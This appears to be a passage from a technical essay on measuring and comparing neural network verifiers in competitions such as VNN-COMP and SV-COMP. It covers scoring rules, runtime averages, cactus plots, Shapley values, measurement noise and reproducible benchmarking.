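Rules unrelated to runtime can also change the rankings. In 2025, the organisers found that rounding made some counterexamples violate the property on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings. For one, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they reran it, and for the other they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

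| 2025 main track | No tolerance | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| NNV, score | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| NNV, incorrect results | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum, score | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| nnenum, incorrect results | 0 | 0 |

With the rounding tolerance, the organisers accepted more counterexamples from other tools, some of which contradicted proofs by NNV. NNV lost 2,850 points before normalisation for the 19 contradicted proofs, equal to the points earned by solving 285 instances. Its final score fell by 99 points, and it swapped places with nnenum. The effect was broadly similar in size to that of correcting the timing error from ERAN's overhead in 2021, which was worth 62 points out of a possible 800.

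### Averages over runtimes

Papers that compare verifiers often report an average runtime, and their authors have to decide what to do with unsolved instances. Suppose two imaginary verifiers run on five instances with a limit of 100 seconds:

| Seconds | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Instance 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Instance 3 | timeout | 20 |
| Instance 4 | timeout | 40 |
| Instance 5 | timeout | 82 |
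| Mean over solved instances | 2 | 30 |
| Mean over instances both solved | 2 | 4 |
| Mean with timeouts counted as 100 s | 60.8 | 30 |
| Mean with timeouts counted as 200 s | 120.8 | 30 |

Averaging runtimes over the instances each tool solved makes tool A look 15 times faster than tool B, mostly because A solved only the two easy ones. B would have had a better mean if it had failed to solve the last three. Averaging only over instances that both tools solved makes the speed comparison fair, and A is twice as fast on those, but this leaves out the hard instances that only B solved.

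Penalised averages include the failures by counting each one as a multiple of the time limit. PAR-2, short for penalised average runtime with a factor of 2, counts an unsolved instance as twice the limit. If a tool leaves a share $u$ of the instances unsolved and takes an average of $m$ seconds on the rest, its average with penalty factor $k$ is

$$\text{PAR-}k = (1-u)\,m + u\,k\,L.$$

The factor $k$ determines how heavily a failure is penalized, and no value is correct for every user. For example, with a limit of 300 seconds, suppose tool C solves 90 of 100 instances in an average of 10 seconds and tool D solves 92 in an average of 40 seconds. C has a better PAR-2 score than D, 69 seconds against 84.8. With $k = 10$, D is better, with 276.8 seconds against 309. The order reverses at $k \approx 4.6$.

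König and colleagues count failures as the limit of 3,600 seconds, without an extra penalty, and average over the instances that at least one of the compared verifiers solved. For CPU verifiers on ReLU networks that classify digits, there were 1,913 such instances. The mean over each tool's own solved instances can be calculated from the published figures:

| Verifier | Solved | Average with failures at 3,600 s | Approximate mean over solved instances |
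|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 s | 52 s |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 s | 98 s |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 s | 162 s |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 s | 7 s |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 s | 1,680 s |

Neurify is about seven times faster than VeriNet when the averages leave out failures, and about seven times slower when they include them. The averages with failures are more useful here because VeriNet solved more than twice as many instances. But most of Neurify's failures came from networks that use an image array format it doesn't accept, and had nothing to do with its speed.

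The GPU verifier BaDNB is a more extreme case. It failed on 1,312 of the 2,500 digit instances, all because of unsupported networks or other errors rather than timeouts. Its published average is 1,760 seconds, of which about 1,747 come from counting these errors as one-hour runs. BaDNB took only about 25 seconds on the instances it could process, so the published average makes it look much slower than it is. Papers should therefore list errors separately from timeouts.

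Totals can mislead in the same way as means over solved instances. In a comparison on the database benchmark nn4sys, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) lists total times of 22.88 seconds for CORA and 1,580.66 seconds for α,β-CROWN. Each total covers only the properties that the tool verified, 2 for CORA and 194 for α,β-CROWN, so the 69-fold difference does not show that CORA is faster.

| nn4sys | Total seconds | Properties verified | Seconds per property |
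|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 22.88 | 2 | 11.4 |
| Marabou | 151.31 | 24 | 6.3 |
| nnenum | 167.55 | 22 | 7.6 |
| PyRAT | 704.55 | 53 | 13.3 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,580.66 | 194 | 8.1 |

Dividing total runtime by the number of properties puts α,β-CROWN ahead of CORA, but it still doesn't show which tool is faster on the same problem, because α,β-CROWN's average includes at least 192 properties that CORA didn't verify. Marabou's low average has the same weakness.

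Total runtimes work well when the tools solve the same instances. On nn4sys, α,β-CROWN and all versions of Clip-and-Verify each verified 194 properties, so their totals can be compared directly. Relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds, 24% less than α,β-CROWN, while complete clipping took 2,846 seconds, 80% more than α,β-CROWN, although it halved the number of subproblems.

The times for lsnc, the neural controller benchmark, are defined the same way. α,β-CROWN's 115 seconds are the total for 40 properties, an average of 2.9 seconds per property. If its 142 million subproblems are also a total, it processed about 1.2 million per second.

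### Cactus plots

A cactus plot shows each tool's runtimes as a curve instead of reducing them to one number. To draw one, a researcher sorts each tool's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plots the time of the $k$-th instance against $k$. Tools that solved more instances have curves that extend further right, and faster tools have lower curves. VNN-COMP's yearly reports contain such plots.

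A horizontal line at any height shows how many instances each tool would have solved with that time limit. In the example above, tool A leads with a limit of 3 seconds because it has solved two instances and B has solved one. The tools are tied at 6 seconds, and B leads at 20 seconds. The ranking changes where two curves cross, so readers can check whether a different limit would change it.

Startup time raises a tool's whole curve by the same number of seconds. On a logarithmic time axis, this mainly distorts the left end, where the easy instances are, so the right end is better evidence about the search itself.

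A plot that pools several benchmarks weights every instance equally, unlike the competition score. In a pooled plot of the 2026 main track, safeNLP would supply almost a third of the instances, and Bright's curve would end to the right of NNV's even though NNV ranked higher. Plotting each benchmark separately avoids this problem.

Sorting also hides which instances a tool solved. The tenth point on one curve usually represents a different instance from the tenth point on another, and two tools with identical curves may have no solved instance in common. A scatter plot keeps the instances matched by showing each one as a point, with one tool's time on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. In König and colleagues' scatter plot of β-CROWN and BaDNB on colour photographs, many points lie far from the diagonal on both sides, so each tool was much faster than the other on many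 instances.

### Verifiers that solve different instances

In the thesis, König objects that competition rankings suggest that one approach is generally best, when a verifier with a low total may still solve problems that defeat every other tool. To measure this, König and colleagues imagine running all verifiers side by side on every instance. If $s(V)$ is the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set $V$ solves, the marginal contribution of verifier $v$ is the number that would be lost without it:

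$$MC_v(V) = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}).$$

Dividing a verifier's marginal contribution by the sum of all verifiers' marginal contributions gives its relative marginal contribution. This measure can badly undervalue similar tools. Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same 100 instances and C solves 10 others. A and B both have a marginal contribution of 0, because each can replace the other, so C has a relative marginal contribution of 1.

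The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, corrects for this. It adds the verifiers one at a time, counts how many new instances each one solves when it joins, and averages over all $n!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_v = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(s(V^{\pi}_v) - s(V^{\pi}_v \setminus \{v\})\bigr),$$

where $V^{\pi}_v$ contains $v$ and the verifiers that join before it in order $\pi$. For solved instances there is a shortcut. If $m$ verifiers solve an instance, each of them is equally likely to join first, so each receives $1/m$ of a point for it. In the example, A and B receive 50 points each and C receives 10.

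These are the relative values for the CPU verifiers on the digit networks:

| Verifier | Solved | Relative marginal contribution | Relative Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Neurify | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

BaBSB solved the fewest instances, yet its relative marginal contribution is higher than VeriNet's. But these shares are based on few instances. VeriNet missed only 114 of the 1,913 instances that at least one CPU verifier solved, so BaBSB could have been the only solver of at most about 30. Marginal contributions also depend heavily on which other tools take part. BaBSB's share fell from 0.22 to 0.00 when the comparison included GPU verifiers.

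β-CROWN, the leading GPU verifier on the same networks, solved 2,247 instances. Its relative marginal contribution is 0.00 because the other two GPU tools together also solved all of them. Ranking by marginal contribution alone would therefore put it last of the three, although its relative Shapley value of 0.42 is the highest.

Shapley values can't show whether two tools complement each other, though. On digit networks with sigmoid functions, β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved the same 304 of the 307 instances that either could solve. Both have a Shapley value of 0.50 because they are almost interchangeable, but König and colleagues read the equal values as a sign of complementary strengths.

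Running two verifiers together is a more direct test. König and colleagues paired CPU verifiers and gave each tool half of the usual hour, so that the pair used no more CPU time than one tool alone. On digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, 1% more than VeriNet alone. On colour photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 5% more than Neurify alone. These gains are modest, though they support König and colleagues' conclusion that no single verifier dominates on all instances.

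Choosing the right tool for a type of network matters more. β-CROWN was far ahead of BaDNB on digits but well behind it on photographs, and a total over both data sets would hide this. Part of β-CROWN's lead on digits comes from BaDNB's errors on digit networks it doesn't support, but users with such networks would get the same errors.

König and colleagues found much less variety when they applied their measures to the 2022 competition. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN led in every category, and VeriNet was the only other tool to solve any instances that β-CROWN missed, though only a few. The CPU tools differed more. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other didn't, and on convolutional networks, Marabou solved several that β-CROWN missed.

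According to König and colleagues, the difference probably arises because the competition's image-classification benchmarks contained only 17 networks, while their study used 79. Some of the variety in their study may also come from running the tools with default settings, whereas the competition teams had adapted their tools to the benchmarks.

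## Measuring and reporting runtimes so that others can check them

Scores and averages are computed from measured runtimes, and those measurements can be wrong. A timer can miss work that a verifier runs in another process, and the same program can run at different speeds on the same machine.

### Processes, memory and leftover files

Many verifiers start other processes, such as a solver or an attack that runs alongside the proof search. On Linux, the standard `time` command counts a child process's CPU time only if the child has ended and its parent has waited for it. *Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) describes how this led to a measurement error in 2013 at SV-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify ordinary software. One verifier combined several analyses, and its measured CPU time was far too low. The organisers noticed only by chance and had to repeat the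 runs with a patched version.

VNN-COMP measures wall-clock time, which doesn't have this problem. But a process that keeps running after its instance has ended can take processor time or GPU memory from the next one, so α,β-CROWN's scripts kill every Python process before each run. Such a cleanup is safe only if the machine runs one instance at a time. *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) shows an SV-COMP start script that kills every running copy of three solvers, so one run could kill the solver of another run on the same machine.

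Memory limits set with `ulimit` have a similar problem because they apply to each process separately, so a tool with four processes could use 64 GB under a 16 GB limit. Without any limit, a tool can use whatever memory is free, which depends on what else is running.

Files from earlier runs can also change a runtime. Wendler and colleagues mention a tool that took 10 seconds longer to start on some machines because of files it had stored in the user's home directory. Its developers didn't know about this. Startup times in VNN-COMP 2026 also differed by 10 seconds between the fastest and slowest tools, so a similar cause could explain some of the puzzling changes in startup overhead from year to year.

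### Noise from hardware and random seeds

Beyer and colleagues measured how much hardware alone can change CPU time. They ran the software verifier CPAchecker on C programs, with one thread per run, and added up the CPU time for the 2,414 programs it solved.

| Change | Increase in CPU time |
|---|---|
| Two runs share one physical core instead of using two | 53% |
| Eight runs share a processor instead of one, at a fixed clock speed | 22% |
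| Eight runs share a processor instead of one, at a variable clock speed | 39% |
| Each run uses memory attached to the other processor | 6.8% |

The clock speed matters because this processor runs at 3.4 GHz when one core is busy and at 3.0 GHz when all eight are. The researchers also found a 14% slowdown when both of the machine's processors were busy. They ruled out disk access, overheating and several other causes, but could not explain the slowdown. The percentages apply to one tool on one machine, and another verifier could be affected more or less.

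VNN-COMP runs one instance at a time, so its own runs don't slow each other down, but other Amazon customers' programs still might. The competition's m5 machine has 64 threads, but Amazon also rents out m5 machines with 96, so the smaller one may share its memory connection with another customer's programs. The competition's rules don't require repeated runs, and nobody can tell from a single runtime how large this effect is. The Model Checking Contest reduces such interference by tying each virtual machine to its own physical cores (MCC, 2026).

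Random seeds add variation that better hardware can't remove. NNV, for example, starts by trying 100 random inputs. If 1% of the permitted inputs violate the property, at least one of the 100 will do so with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

NNV would settle the instance almost immediately in 63% of runs and need slower methods in the rest. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but readers can't tell from one seed whether a fast answer was lucky.

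### BenchExec and its use in SV-COMP

Beyer and colleagues developed BenchExec, an open-source program that controls most of these effects with two features of the Linux kernel, control groups and namespaces. A control group contains a tool and all the processes it starts, so the kernel can measure and limit their resources together. BenchExec can also freeze all the processes in the group before ending them, so that none can start a new one in the meantime. Namespaces hide other processes from the tool and give each run its own temporary directory. BenchExec also assigns each run fixed cores and memory attached to the same processor.

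Tools for measuring runtime need regular maintenance as processors change. Wendler and colleagues note that some recent processors contain up to three kinds of core, so two runs can differ in speed just because they used different kinds of core.

In 2026, SV-COMP used BenchExec for 1,069,940 verification runs, which took nine years of CPU time, according to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. Its measurement rules differ from VNN-COMP's in several ways:

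| | SV-COMP 2026 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 15 minutes of CPU time | wall-clock limit for each instance |
| Processor | 4 threads | whole machine, 32 or 64 threads |
| Memory | 15 GB | whole machine, 128 or 256 GB |
| Machines | cluster of identical machines | two types of Amazon machine |
| Measurement | BenchExec | the competition's own platform |
| Role of runtime in the ranking | time limit and tie-breaks | time limit |

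SV-COMP limits each run to four threads and 15 GB of memory, which many computers can spare, so its runs are easier to repeat elsewhere. VNN-COMP can't simply copy these rules, because BenchExec is designed for tools that compute only on the CPU. Beyer and colleagues left out GPUs because there was no common way to measure different models. In 2026, ten of the 13 VNN-COMP tools ran on the GPU machine. BenchExec could still measure their wall-clock time and clean up their processes, but the organisers would need another tool to measure or limit GPU memory. BenchExec also blocks network access by default, so a verifier whose solver contacts a licence server would fail unless the organisers allowed the connection.

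SV-COMP also requires every verifier to have a licence that lets anyone rerun it and publish the results. If VNN-COMP extended such a rule to solvers and other required software, it would affect most of the highest-placed tools of 2026, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

### Bias that repeated runs don't reveal

Repeating a measurement reduces random noise, but it doesn't help if the setup favours one program every time. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, tested whether the C compiler gcc produces faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at O2. They varied two details that should not matter: the order in which they passed compiled files to the linker (the program that joins them) and the total length of the environment variables (text settings that Linux passes to every program).

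For the test program perlbench, the runtime with O2 divided by the runtime with O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 depending on the link order. For another program, lbm, it ranged from 0.88 to 1.09 depending on the length of the environment variables. A researcher could therefore have concluded that O3 sped up or slowed down either program. Each ratio came from five runs per optimisation level, and these runs varied little, so more repetitions would only have made a wrong conclusion look more certain.

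The environment variables affect runtime because Linux loads them into memory before the program's stack, which holds local variables. Longer environment variables shift the stack, which can change how well the data line up with the processor's internal buffers. When the researchers fixed the stack's position, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment variables into another part of its memory.

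To reduce the bias, Mytkowicz and colleagues measured perlbench in 484 setups, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes. On average, O3 made the program 0.7% faster (±0.3 percentage points). Most programs were less sensitive than perlbench and lbm. On the newer of two processors, the median program's ratio varied by 0.02 with link order and 0.01 with environment size. But the median speed-up in the papers they surveyed was 10%, so a bias as large as perlbench's could account for many published improvements.

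Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, studied languages with just-in-time compilation. Researchers who time programs in these languages usually discard the first few repetitions, when compilation takes place, and assume that the program then runs at a steady top speed. To test this, Barrett and colleagues ran small programs 2,000 times in each of 30 fresh processes. Before each process, they rebooted the machine, let it return to its normal temperature and switched off the network.

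At most 43.5% of the combinations of language system and program reliably reached a steady top speed, and on one of the three machines only 30% did. On another, 17% of processes became slower over time and 9% never reached a steady speed. Compilation and automatic memory management explained only some of this behavior.

Neither study tested a neural network verifier. A verifier that does its arithmetic in compiled code on the CPU could well have the same layout bias as perlbench. GPU tools are probably less affected, since moving the CPU's stack doesn't move the data on the graphics card. Such a bias would rarely change a VNN-COMP score, but a paper that reports a 5% speed-up should test both methods in several setups.

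Barrett and colleagues' results matter less while VNN-COMP starts a new process for every instance, because every run then includes compilation. They would matter more in batch mode, where the organisers would have to publish runtimes in the order the tool processed the instances, instead of assuming that all but the first few ran at a steady speed. Barrett and colleagues didn't test Julia, JAX or MATLAB, so it is unclear how often verifiers that use them would slow down or fail to reach a steady speed.

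The version of a programming language can also affect runtimes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that verify systems with neural network controllers. One of these tools, JuliaReach, became significantly slower after updates to the Julia compiler, and its team had to rework parts of the code.

### Repetitions, paired comparisons and timeouts

Suppose a verifier takes 41, 43, 40, 47 and 44 seconds on five runs of the same instance. The average is 43 seconds and the standard deviation $s$ is 2.7. With $n$ runs, the 95% confidence interval is

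$$\bar T \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ is 2.78 for five runs. This gives 43 ± 3.4 seconds. A rival that averages 45 seconds is not clearly slower.

Five runs of one instance don't show how the verifier performs on others. To compare two tools on a benchmark, it is best to compare them instance by instance. In the next example, both tools have a limit of 100 seconds:

| Instance | Tool A, seconds | Tool B, seconds | B's time divided by A's |
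|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 56 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 70 | timeout | more than 1.4 |

On the first five instances, A averages 15.4 seconds and B averages 23. If we treat the two columns as unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −21 to 36 seconds, so we can't tell which tool is faster. The interval is wide because some instances are much harder than others. Dividing B's runtime by A's on each instance removes that variation. The geometric mean of these ratios is 1.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.79, so B is clearly slower.

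The timeout on instance 6 is a censored observation, meaning that it gives only a lower bound of 100 seconds on B's runtime. B could need 101 seconds or 10,000. Leaving the instance out or counting it as exactly 100 seconds would favour B.

Some statistics can be computed from just the lower bound on a timed-out runtime. B's median runtime over all six instances is 24 seconds, however long it would have taken on the last one. A sign test uses only which tool was faster on each instance. If the tools were equally fast, one of them would be faster on all of the first five instances with probability $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.3%. When the timeout is included, one tool is faster on all six, and the probability falls to 3.1%.

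The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, estimates the share of instances still unsolved after $t$ seconds:

$$\hat U(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of instances solved at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still running just before $t_i$. If all instances have the same time limit, the estimate gives the same information as a cactus plot. It is more useful when limits differ, but it assumes that the limits are unrelated to difficulty, so it will be biased if a benchmark's proposer gave the hard instances more time. Crashes and "unknown" answers also need separate treatment, because more time wouldn't have helped.

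Instances that use the same network tend to be similarly hard, so 186 ACAS Xu instances provide less evidence than 186 unrelated problems. Researchers can account for this by bootstrapping over networks. They draw 45 networks at random from the benchmark's 45, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

Running every tool in the 2026 main track four more times would cost up to about $21,000 in machine time, based on the earlier estimate of $5,200 for one extra run. Since noise rarely changes the score when a runtime is far from the time limit, VNN-COMP could avoid most of this cost by repeating only the instances that a tool took more than half the time limit to solve, plus a sample of its timeouts.

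### What outsiders can recompute

VNN-COMP publishes its benchmarks and results each year. Anyone can use the runtimes and scoring script from the 2021 results to recompute the ranking with different overheads or a different bonus rule, without rerunning the verifiers.

Readers can also use the results to compare tools on the same instance. On the ACAS Xu instance that nnenum solved in 6.4 seconds, Marabou reached the 116-second limit. Readers can conclude that Marabou needed at least 18 times as long, but they can't tell how much longer it would have taken. They also can't tell from the published times how much a tool's runtime varies, or how much of that time it spent in a solver.

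Counterexamples are easier to check than runtimes. Ladner and colleagues list the exact software versions they used to run the networks in 2026, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and Python 3.12. Others can install these versions and test a counterexample without the verifier or its licence. A few borderline cases may still give a different result on another processor.

Checking the runtimes themselves requires running the tools again. The organisers' earlier automation code was public but hard to reuse. According to VNN-COMP's own notes, users may find packages missing and need "some magic" to start the web server. The evaluation platform that Ladner and colleagues released in 2026 makes reruns easier. They released it mainly so that teams could test their tools without using up the competition's Amazon budget, but outsiders can also use it to repeat runs on their own server with different seeds,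 solvers or settings. Absolute runtimes will differ from the official ones unless the server has the same hardware.

SV-COMP goes further in preserving old results by storing its tasks, tools and results, including log files, in a permanent archive (SV-COMP, 2026). VNN-COMP's reports identify most tools by their code version, but a few years later an installation script may download newer libraries or fail because the old ones are gone. Archiving each tool's complete container would prevent this where licences permit.

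### A model report for two invented verifiers

Alder and Birch are two invented verifiers. Alder propagates bounds on a GPU, while Birch relies on a MILP solver. Their imaginary benchmark has 100 instances with a limit of 120 seconds each. A report on the comparison could start with the setup:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python 3.12 with PyTorch | C++ |
| Machine | g5.8xlarge with an A10G | m5.16xlarge, no GPU |
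| Arithmetic | 32-bit | 64-bit |
| Solver | none | Gurobi 12.0, 64 threads |
| Configuration | one published file | one published file |
| Tuning | 10 hours on 50 other instances | 10 hours on the same 50 |
| Median startup in 20 starts | 5.0 s (range 4.9–5.5) | 0.3 s (range 0.3–0.4) |
| Work before the timer starts | none | none |
| Runs per instance | 5, with different seeds | 5, with different seeds |

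The table first gives results with raw times, then with startup subtracted and the time limits extended to match. The last three rows also subtract startup, and each changes one other thing. A tool solves an instance if it succeeds in at least three of the five runs. The times cover the 52 instances that both tools solved in every comparison. The last column gives the geometric mean of the paired ratios with its 95% confidence interval.

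| Comparison | Solved by Alder | Solved by Birch | Median time, Alder | Median time, Birch | Alder's time divided by Birch's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw times | 84 | 71 | 7.1 s | 4.0 s | 1.7 (1.5–2.0) |
| Startup subtracted | 85 | 71 | 2.1 s | 3.7 s | 0.59 (0.50–0.70) |
| Both on the g5 | 85 | 69 | 2.1 s | 4.6 s | 0.48 (0.40–0.57) |
| Birch with HiGHS | 85 | 58 | 2.1 s | 14 s | 0.15 (0.12–0.19) |
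| Default settings | 80 | 64 | 4.0 s | 3.8 s | 1.1 (0.91–1.3) |

Alder solved more instances than Birch in every row. The gap is smallest with raw times, where Alder alone solved 19 instances and Birch alone solved 6. If the two tools were equally good and the instances independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. The conclusion that Alder solves more of these problems within two minutes therefore holds under every correction.

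Birch is faster on the problems both verifiers can solve only when startup time is included. Raw times, which include startup, are what matter to someone who checks one property at a time from the command line. Once startup is subtracted, Alder is faster with tuned settings, and with default settings the difference is too small to say which is faster.

Even the first conclusion depends on the time limit. With a raw limit of 5 seconds, Alder would spend nearly all of its time starting up and solve almost nothing, while Birch would still solve many of the easy instances.
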